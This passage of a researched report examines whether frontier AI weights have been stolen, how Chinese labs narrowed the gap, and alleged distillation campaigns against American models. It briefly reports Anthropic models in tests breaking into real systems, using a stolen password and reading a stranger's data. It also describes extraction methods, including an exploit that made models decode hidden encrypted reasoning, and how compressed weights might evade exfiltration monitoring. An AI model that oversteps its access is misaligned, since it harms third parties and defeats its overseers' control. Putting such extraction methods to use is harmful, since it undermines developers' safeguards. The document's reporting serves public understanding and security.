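The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none of the five appears to have published an answer to Khanna since, though some may have answered him privately. They had no obligation to answer, because his party was in the minority in the House and the senior minority member cannot normally force a company to produce documents.

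Khanna may not have known of a major theft, since his letters asked the companies whether anyone had tried. But he may have heard of cases in confidence and wanted the companies to put them on record.

Seven weeks later, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) set out the case against Chinese AI models. In the foreword, the chairmen compared them with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress paid to have removed from American networks. One of the five main findings is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", but none is about stolen weights. A weight theft would have been the most alarming fact in the report, so its absence from the findings is some evidence that the committee had no case it could discuss openly. However, the report has a classified annex, where a secret case would go.

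Anthropic had stronger reasons than any politician to be careful about what it left out. On 26 October 2026 it filed the documents required to sell its shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it warned that government hackers or insiders could obtain confidential information about its models, and that outsiders could pressure employees to share it. Anthropic described these dangers as possibilities, and American companies can get into trouble for describing a danger as hypothetical when they know it has already occurred. In October 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, penalised the technology company Unisys for doing this after intruders had taken gigabytes of its data.

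In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had got into real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that these incidents had not been public before, and that the filing contained more about risks than a confidential draft Reuters had seen. Anthropic told investors that one of its models had used a stolen password and read a stranger's personal data, so it would probably also have told them about a known theft of its current weights. It might have left out the theft of an old model as too minor to matter to investors, and it could not have disclosed a theft it had not noticed.

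Anthropic told investors that it had delayed the start of training on a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times. It is unclear whether this was the six-week delay that Amodei attributed mainly to other concerns. Either way, the decision shows that Anthropic took the risk of a future theft seriously, but a company would take the same precaution whether or not it had already lost something.

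### Why Ladish expected that it had already happened

In his February 2024 talk, Ladish said he expected that model weights had already been stolen. This was a judgement, not a report of a known case, but it went further than any of the warnings of 2020 to 2023, which at most treated theft as something to plan for.

His expectation follows fairly naturally from his view that most labs' defences were between SL2 and SL3, since a capable state that made a serious attempt would probably have got past them. His expectation also requires only one theft at one lab. If five labs each had an independent 13 per cent chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 50 per cent.

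The argument's weak point is that it infers from states' ability to steal weights that they did so. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few governments considered language models strategically important, and Ladish and Heim's own forecast about state attackers depended on governments doing so. Most spy agencies had little interest in GPT-3, if they knew of it. For much of the period between ChatGPT's release and Ladish's talk, GPT-4 was the only closed model clearly ahead of the others. So there may have been only about a year in which theft was both attractive and likely to succeed, and a state would also have needed time to plan it. Ladish's expectation looks more plausible for the years since his talk, when the models became more valuable and governments more interested.

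### How a theft could stay hidden

The best state hackers can go unnoticed for years. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Those victims ran infrastructure, and AI labs may have better monitoring. But Google took more than eighteen months to notice Ding's uploads, even though he was an amateur using his work laptop.

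Labs that notice a theft have few duties to tell the public. Since December 2023, companies whose shares trade on American stock exchanges have had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. This rule covers Google's parent company and Meta, but they decide what is material. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the period in which the warnings can be tested, except for the last weeks, after Anthropic's filing. American data breach laws mostly protect personal information, which doesn't include model weights. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury.

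The EU goes further. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, commits them to report a serious security breach that affects a model, including the loss of its weights, to the EU's AI Office within days. The office does not have to publish these reports, so regulators could know of a theft without the public hearing about it. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that experts responded to the December 2026 security ratings by calling for greater government oversight. If labs had to report thefts publicly, after enough time to fix the weakness, the absence of reports would be much stronger evidence than it is now that no thefts had occurred.

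Most serious thieves would also keep quiet. A state that had a copy of a frontier model could run it on isolated machines for hacking or research, and could steal the next model too if the lab did not know how it had got in. Announcing the theft would put that access at risk. A company that sold a stolen model openly would risk lawsuits and sanctions, so it would probably train the model further and rename it. Only someone who wanted fame, a ransom or a free model for everyone would gain from publicity, and the people in the table fit that description.

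### What might give a thief away

Copying a frontier model's weights out of a lab means moving hundreds of gigabytes or more, which a monitoring system may notice if it tracks how much data each machine normally sends. But labs often copy weights for legitimate reasons, for instance to the data centres that serve their customers, some of which belong to other companies. Theft along one of those routes could be hard to tell from a routine transfer. A thief can also compress the weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the size to a quarter with some loss of quality, and Miqu's files were compressed copies of this general kind. GPT-3's 350 gigabytes would shrink to less than 90, which would take about ten days to send at 100 kilobytes a second, roughly the rate of a low-quality video call.

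Developers can also hide marks in a model. They can train it to give a peculiar answer to a secret phrase, which lets them test a suspected copy without seeing its weights. They can also make tiny, harmless changes to the weights that differ between customers' copies, which can show whose copy leaked. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model carried a mark. Neither kind of mark helps when a model is on an intelligence agency's closed network, because the lab can't reach it, and further training may erase the mark.

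A lab might also recognise a stolen model by its behaviour. In June 2024 a small team that included Stanford students withdrew Llama 3-V, a model that reads images, after the Chinese company ModelBest showed that it made the same mistakes as a ModelBest model. Both could read ancient characters on a set of bamboo strips at Tsinghua University, a skill that came from training data ModelBest had never published. This was not theft in the sense used here, because ModelBest had released its weights for others to use, and the team's offence was hiding where theirs came from. But the same comparison would work on a stolen copy that its new owner sold to the public.

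The comparison has to be strict because distillation also makes models alike. A model trained on another's answers can pick up the other model's characteristic phrases and sometimes its name. It is much less likely to give nearly the same probability to every possible next word, or to fail in the same way on the same meaningless input. No lab has publicly presented such evidence against a rival.

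People are probably a better source than any of these technical signs. Tips from people who knew what had happened exposed both Ding and the OpenAI breach. American spies might also find a copy in a foreign laboratory, but their agency would be reluctant to announce it, since that would tell the foreign government how it was found out. Independent inspectors could help if they had access to a lab's logs. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for outside evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah. He wanted them to assess the models' capabilities and the labs' safety measures, but the same access could let them look for traces of old intrusions.

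### How much the silence should change anyone's mind

If any theft of a frontier model's weights had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public by now, the lack of reports should lower a starting estimate of 50 per cent that one has happened to about 44 per cent. In 100 imaginary histories, 50 would contain a theft, and the public would have heard about it in 10 of those. Of the 90 histories with no public report, 40 would contain a theft, which is about 44 per cent.

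If a theft had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, only 10 of the 50 thefts would have stayed hidden. Of the 60 histories with no publicly known theft, 10 would include a hidden one, so the estimate would fall to about 17 per cent. In general, the absence of public reports multiplies the odds of a theft by the chance that a theft would have stayed secret.

| Estimate before considering the silence | Estimate after, if a theft had a 20% chance of becoming public | Estimate after, if it had an 80% chance |
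|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% |
| 90% | 88% | 64% |

Whether 20 or 80 per cent is the better estimate depends on the thief. Weights taken by someone who wanted to publish or sell them would very probably have surfaced, and 80 per cent may be too low. For theft by a state, the evidence favours a figure near 20 per cent. A lab would have to notice the theft first, and labs that reviewers rate at or just below SL3 would probably miss most thefts by the best state hackers. If they noticed one in four, and two-thirds of those became public within a few years, the chance of a theft becoming public would be about 17 per cent. Both fractions are guesses, and the second is on the high side, given that OpenAI's much smaller breach stayed out of the press for 15 months before it was reported. A theft in the last few months would be even less likely to have become public.

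Separating state thieves from noisier ones affects the estimated chance of a theft less than it affects who the likely thief is. If the initial 50 per cent consists of a 40 per cent chance of theft by a state and a 10 per cent chance of theft by someone noisier, the two figures above imply that the silence lowers the total to about 40 per cent. Nearly all of that is the chance of theft by a state.

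The absence of known cases is stronger evidence against many thefts than against one. If each theft had a 20 per cent chance of exposure, a single theft would stay secret four times in five, but ten independent thefts would all stay secret only about one time in ten. This somewhat overstates the evidence, since ten thefts by one agency through the same undiscovered weakness would not be independent. It is still unlikely that several different groups have regularly been stealing frontier models without a single case becoming known.

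This evidence doesn't establish how likely theft was to begin with, and the lack of public reports since 2022 does little to settle the disagreement. Someone who shared Ladish's expectation in 2024 can reasonably hold most of it today, and someone who thought theft unlikely has slightly more reason to think so.

### Verdict on claim 4

Claim 4, that thieves would steal model weights, remains open. It came true in the literal sense just over six months after DasSarma's interview, when NovelAI's models were stolen. But the warnings were about frontier labs, and no one in a position to know has publicly confirmed a theft from one of them. Amateurs and criminals have had several years to publish or sell a stolen frontier model, and none is known to have done so. That is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the claim, that even weak attackers could steal the weights. It does little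 to rule out that a state has stolen a model and kept it secret.

DasSarma's answer to Wiblin has held up better than Ladish's later one, because she allowed that the thefts might not happen. If the companies published answers to Khanna's letters, those would be useful new evidence, but a company could truthfully report no thefts and still have missed one.

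## How quickly did Chinese developers catch up, and how much was their own work?

Chinese developers were about two years behind the best American AI models in 2023 and about half a year behind in late 2026. The leading ones are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Moonshot, which makes Kimi; Zhipu, which makes GLM; and the internet company Alibaba, which makes Qwen. If they narrowed the gap with stolen weights or secrets, then theft did reduce the leaders' advantage, as claim 5 predicted, even though nobody has reported such a theft. But these companies have published much of what they did, so outsiders can judge how much of their progress could have come from theft.

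### How far behind were they in 2023?

In June 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and two co-authors argued in Foreign Affairs that China trailed in language models by "years, not months", a passage quoted in ChinaTalk's *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*. Chinese researchers had told them that the gap was at least two or three years.

One of the co-authors, Jeffrey Ding, gave a better-supported figure in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. He had compared scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and found that Chinese labs matched GPT-3 about one and a half to two years after its release. The higher estimate was mostly opinion, and ChinaTalk complained five months later that hardly anyone had tried the Chinese models to check it. But Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, also put the gap at two years or more in early 2024, according to Fortune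 (2024), and he had little reason to criticize his own company's products.

### How large is the gap now?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, its researchers measured how long it had been since an American model first beat that day's best Chinese score. The gap averaged seven months between 2023 and December 2025. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

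That average understates how far behind Chinese labs were in 2023. The index has no scores from before January 2023, so in June of that year Epoch could not have found a gap of more than about five months, even if the true gap was three years. The time Chinese labs took to match particular American models is a better guide to the trend. They took 18 to 24 months to match GPT-3 and 14 months to match GPT-4. In Epoch's later scores, Alibaba and Zhipu matched GPT-5 at the start of April 2026, about eight months after its release.

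Epoch also publishes a shorter lag for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They were about three months behind the best models in October 2025 and have averaged four months behind since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but this lag and the Chinese lag cover different sets of models. Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its best models private, while OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published weights. The strongest open-weight model in mid-2024 was Meta's Llama 3.1, so the shorter lag is partly due to American models.

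Developers' own test results can also make the gap look small. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report implied about two. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, and two of them were not public. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and scored the models on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

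*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking skills. It put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Both newly tested models were Chinese. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on 70 short tasks, but only models seven months older on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether Chinese labs would match the big jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

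How close Moonshot's Kimi K3 came to the leading American models depends heavily on the test. When it appeared in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have disappeared, partly because users comparing answers side by side had ranked K3 above Claude Opus 4.8. K3 also topped a ranking of code for web pages, but it solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The Decoder also reported that British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models at hacking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

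Percentages are the least informative way to express the gap, because they depend on how a test's scale is spaced. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) took its figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the latest index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a gap of 28 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. On an older index from the same firm, which the engineer Sebastian Raschka uses to compare models over time, the two models scored 368 and 337, a gap of 8 per cent.

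Raschka's figures, as given in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, also show that measuring only on release days captures the gap between Chinese and American labs at its smallest. On the day of its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model that was 64 days old. By 3 December, it was still the best open-weight model, and the American model was 93 days old.

| Period | What the estimate compares | Lag |
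|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese and American language models, in the opinion of Chinese researchers | At least 2 to 3 years |
| 2020 to about 2022 | GPT-3 and the first Chinese models to match it (Jeffrey Ding) | 18 to 24 months |
| 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
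| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | Leading open-weight models and closed models, hacking only (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

All these measures count from public release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models unreleased for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. This is one writer's estimate, but its direction is surely right. Someone who stole an unreleased model would gain those extra months too.

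### What DeepSeek invented

DeepSeek has published the most detailed account of how a Chinese lab caught up. Its first large language model, released in late 2023, closely followed the design of Meta's Llama. Its December 2024 technical report on a model called V3 described a design that differed a good deal from anything an American lab had published.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts network. In an ordinary network, every weight is used in the calculation for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Most of V3's layers are instead divided into 256 small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Only about 37 billion of V3's 671 billion weights, or 5.5 per cent, are therefore used for a given token, which greatly reduces the computing needed. Google researchers had published the basic idea in 2017. Routers in such networks tend to pick the same few experts,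 and the others learn nothing. The usual remedy was to penalise the network during training for uneven use, but this interferes with learning to predict text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small handicap in the router's selection, which it raised when the expert was used too much and lowered when it was used too little.

DeepSeek's other main saving was in memory. To generate text, a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, a process called attention, so it keeps two lists of numbers for every earlier token in the chip's fastest memory. A long conversation can fill that memory. DeepSeek's model instead stores a single, much shorter list per token and computes what it needs from that. When DeepSeek introduced this method in May 2024, it reported that the new model needed 93 per cent less of this memory than its predecessor.

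Some of DeepSeek's work solved a problem that American labs did not have. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the US restricted exports in October 2022. H800s exchange data with one another at about half the speed of the version sold elsewhere. DeepSeek's engineers wrote very low-level code that set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage this traffic. Stolen documents from an American lab would not have contained that solution, because American labs could buy the faster chips.

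### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had shown a model of this kind, o1, four months earlier. OpenAI said it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards, but it did not publish the detailed method and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

In its paper on R1, DeepSeek described its training method. It started with the base version of V3 and set it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers software can check. The model made several attempts at each problem, and a program gave each attempt a reward. DeepSeek then adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The strength of the adjustment depended on (r − m)/s, where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's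 rewards. If four of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula gives about +1.7 for each right attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Success on a hard problem therefore counts for more than success on an easy one. Earlier methods, including a popular one that OpenAI published in 2017, needed a second network to estimate how good each attempt was. DeepSeek's method didn't need one because it compared attempts within a group.

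An experimental version trained only in this way, without human-written examples of reasoning, went from solving about 16 per cent of problems in a demanding American school mathematics competition to more than 70 per cent. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek began the final R1's training with some worked examples.

After DeepSeek released R1, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He might not have known if there had been a theft, but he credited DeepSeek even though OpenAI had good reason to play down a rival's achievement.

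### What the $6 million left out

DeepSeek's report on V3 put training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek noted that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips, which DeepSeek owned. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost well over $1 billion. DeepSeek later reported that R1's additional training cost $294,000, again excluding the research behind it.

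Much of the press compared DeepSeek's $6 million with an American lab's total spending. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, American companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to train their models, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after DeepSeek's R1 came out. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that month that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. He said it cost much less than they did, but roughly what one would expect given how fast costs were already falling. He was campaigning for export controls, so he had a reason to make DeepSeek look unexceptional.

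Epoch's estimates suggest that DeepSeek's figure is at least possible. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released seven months later, took about 4.9 × 10^24 and got almost the same score. Epoch also estimates that xAI used nearly 90 times as much computing as DeepSeek to reach a similar score with Grok 3.

### Moonshot and Alibaba

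Other Chinese labs built on DeepSeek's work and added their own. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a trillion weights and largely follows V3's design. Moonshot's main contribution was to the optimiser, the rule for turning a model's errors into changes to its weights. An American researcher, Keller Jordan, had published an optimiser called Muon in late 2024 that worked well on small models. Moonshot worked out how to keep it stable on very large ones, and reported that it needed about half as much computation as the standard method.

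Alibaba's Qwen team changed attention, the mechanism a model uses to compare the tokens in a text. Models tend to waste much of their attention on the first token, and the team found that a simple gate, which lets the network turn down the result of each comparison, largely fixes this. The team trained more than 30 versions of a model to find out which kind of gate worked, and a stolen document could not have replaced those experiments. The paper won one of the best-paper awards at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025.

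### Published research and returning researchers

The Chinese labs also relied heavily on work that others had published. The basic design of all these models comes from a paper Google published in 2017. Chinese and American labs also mostly train on the same Western internet, as Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, since Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content. In 2024, however, Fortune attributed China's lag partly to the limited amount of text behind its internet censorship system.

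Some know-how reached China through researchers who had studied or worked in the United States. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, earned his doctorate there, and Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI before becoming Tencent's chief AI scientist. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, thinks such cases are misleading. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. A single returnee can still help a lab a lot, because someone who knows which of ten approaches worked can spare it from trying the other nine. Much of this transfer is lawful, and it leaves hardly any evidence either way.

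### Chips as the limit

Chinese labs have depended on American chips, which have become harder to get legally. DeepSeek could buy its H800s legally until the US banned their export to China in October 2023. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which it either had smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. By November 2026 the US had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed its releases as a result. Tom's Hardware said the gap between American and Chinese labs might widen to nine months, but American labs were also making distillation harder, so the effect of the chip rules is difficult to isolate.

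Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave the clearest account of the shortage in remarks to his investors that leaked in July 2026. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and Huawei could give him only 16,000, or 8 per cent. His request would have taken more than a quarter of the 750,000 that Huawei expected to make that year for all of China's AI companies. He thought the shortage would last at least three years and called it "currently basically unsolvable". Liang had a motive to blame his suppliers, since he was explaining to investors why he was behind, but others in the industry had described the same problem. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives at a summit in Beijing said American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's. It also reports that Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's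 Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 per cent.

A company as short of chips as Liang's has more reason to want stolen weights. The 2023 student memo made the same argument about China in general. But a stolen frontier model would advance a Chinese company only by about as much as it trails the frontier, perhaps six to nine months. The company would then need chips to train a successor, and it would also need them to serve millions of customers.

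An intelligence service needs fewer chips than an AI company because it could run one stolen model for a few hundred hackers or analysts on a modest number of machines. The chip shortage therefore makes theft more attractive to both, but theft is much more useful to a state that wants a tool than to a company that wants to stay at the frontier.

### What the papers prove

A paper shows that its authors knew a method, but not how they learned it. The strongest evidence of independent skill is work that nobody else had published and that suited the developer's own circumstances, such as DeepSeek's code for the slower chips. DeepSeek also released V3 and R1 for anyone to download, so outsiders could confirm that the networks have the design it described. R1's training method also works for people who have only the paper. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced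 its basic effect on a small model and a simple number game for about $30 of computing.

Other achievements show mainly that the methods had already been published. DeepSeek's first model borrowed Llama's design, and the developers of China's counterparts to GPT-3 had OpenAI's paper to work from. High benchmark scores prove little on their own, because a lab can reach them by original research, by copying another model's answers or by training on questions like those in the test.

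### What is left for theft to explain

The published weights of V3 and R1, DeepSeek's best-known models, show that these models are not disguised copies of GPT-4 or o1, which would be the crudest form of theft. Both use DeepSeek's own compressed attention and arrangement of experts, and further training cannot easily give a stolen model a different internal design.

The pace of Chinese progress is also evidence against a large role for stolen weights. A developer that stole the best American model and sold it would have caught up immediately, but according to Epoch, every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American, and Chinese labs stayed at least four months behind. The known thefts explain even less of the progress, since Linwei Ding's start-up failed and many of the secrets he took concerned Google's own chips, which the Chinese labs do not use.

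According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the leading American labs had about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should have given them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, and ChinaTalk doubts that better Chinese engineering explains it, since labs with more chips can run more experiments. But xAI's experience with Grok 3 shows that labs can differ enormously in how much they get out of the same computing power, so nobody can calculate the expected lead to within a few months.

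The catch-up can therefore be explained without theft of weights. Most of it has documented causes in published research, the labs' own engineering and American chips. Distillation also contributed, but how much is disputed. This largely supports what a reader told Ladish and Heim in 2022, that little important research passes between rivals through espionage. Theft of technical secrets is harder to rule out, because a finished model would look the same whether a hint came from a spy or from a new employee's memory. Testers' estimates of the gap range from three to nine months, so if stolen hints saved the Chinese labs a month or two, nobody could detect it.

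## How much did distillation contribute, and was it the theft that had been warned of?

American officials and AI companies accuse Chinese developers of closing much of the gap with American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Chinese companies did not need anyone's weights for this, because they queried American models, as any customer can, and kept the answers. The accusers have published very large counts of alleged exchanges, but these don't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

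### How distillation works

The developer first writes questions about a skill it wants to copy from a stronger model, called the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes an approximate example of such a prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst whose conclusions rest on "complete and transparent reasoning". One such request looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

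Next the developer collects the answers and filters out the bad ones, for instance by running any code they contain. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest one token at a time. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the teacher's choice. If the student gave the teacher's token a 10 per cent chance, the penalty is 2.3. If training raises that chance to 60 per cent, the penalty falls to 0.5. Developers use the same penalty when they train on web pages, so distillation needs better text but no special training method.

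In a more informative version of distillation from 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google trained student models on the probabilities a teacher model gave to every possible answer. A customer normally sees only the words the teacher picked, and so learns less from each word than the model's owner would.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains the student on the teacher's judgements without using text the teacher wrote.

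A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, includes a small example of openly reported distillation. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They also cautioned that developers who relied too much on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

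### How customers reached the hidden reasoning

The most useful text for distillation is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because it shows the steps as well as the result. American companies usually hide this reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Alibaba's operators attached to every request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning first, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

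A cleverer method exploited how the companies store reasoning. OpenAI encrypts it and sends the encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with each later request so that OpenAI doesn't have to keep a copy. An attacker could move a block from one conversation to another and ask the model there to write out its contents. Independent researchers tested a version of this on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July 2026. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The attack stopped working after the researchers reported the flaw.

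### What a student model can learn

Distillation transfers style and format easily but knowledge poorly. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these models nearly as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that they had learned its confident style and hardly any of its accuracy. They improved on tasks like those in their training data but very little on others.

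Distillation transfers reasoning much better. In early 2025 a group led from Stanford trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model. Its score on a demanding school mathematics competition rose from 27 per cent to at least 50 per cent. The Qwen model's original training had already covered trillions of tokens, and the examples seem to have taught it to use what it had learned by working longer and checking its work.

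These results fit the distinction between pre-training and post-training that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution drew in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, builds its basic abilities and needs great computing power. Post-training refines how it does particular tasks, and another model's answers help most at this stage. Distillation can therefore make a strong base model much more useful, but it can't produce the base model itself.

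Someone who held the weights would have the whole model, including abilities nobody had thought to ask about, and could run it without training anything. A distiller must already have a capable model and gets an imperfect copy of selected skills. In a memo that reached the press in April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios acknowledged that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities but said they sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

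A distiller has one advantage over a thief, who would have to break in again to get a newly released model, while the distiller can reach it through an account. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### The accusations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but gave no figures. Moon (2026) wrote in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* that OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated DeepSeek and banned accounts they suspected of distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's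 access restrictions, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

Anthropic published far more detail that month, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. In June it accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

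The US government repeated the accusation on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which they call Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

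Two days later Anthropic raised its numbers. It now attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, according to Infobae. With smaller amounts for Zhipu and others, the total came to nearly 200 million. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly sent Claude about 300,000 of its own customers' requests in ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's.

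OpenAI followed on 30 September, reporting 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July. It believed that people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of them. It did not say how many attempts succeeded. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot. The attempts also came too late to explain Kimi K3, Moonshot's best-known model, which the company released on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026).

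### Problems in the government's account

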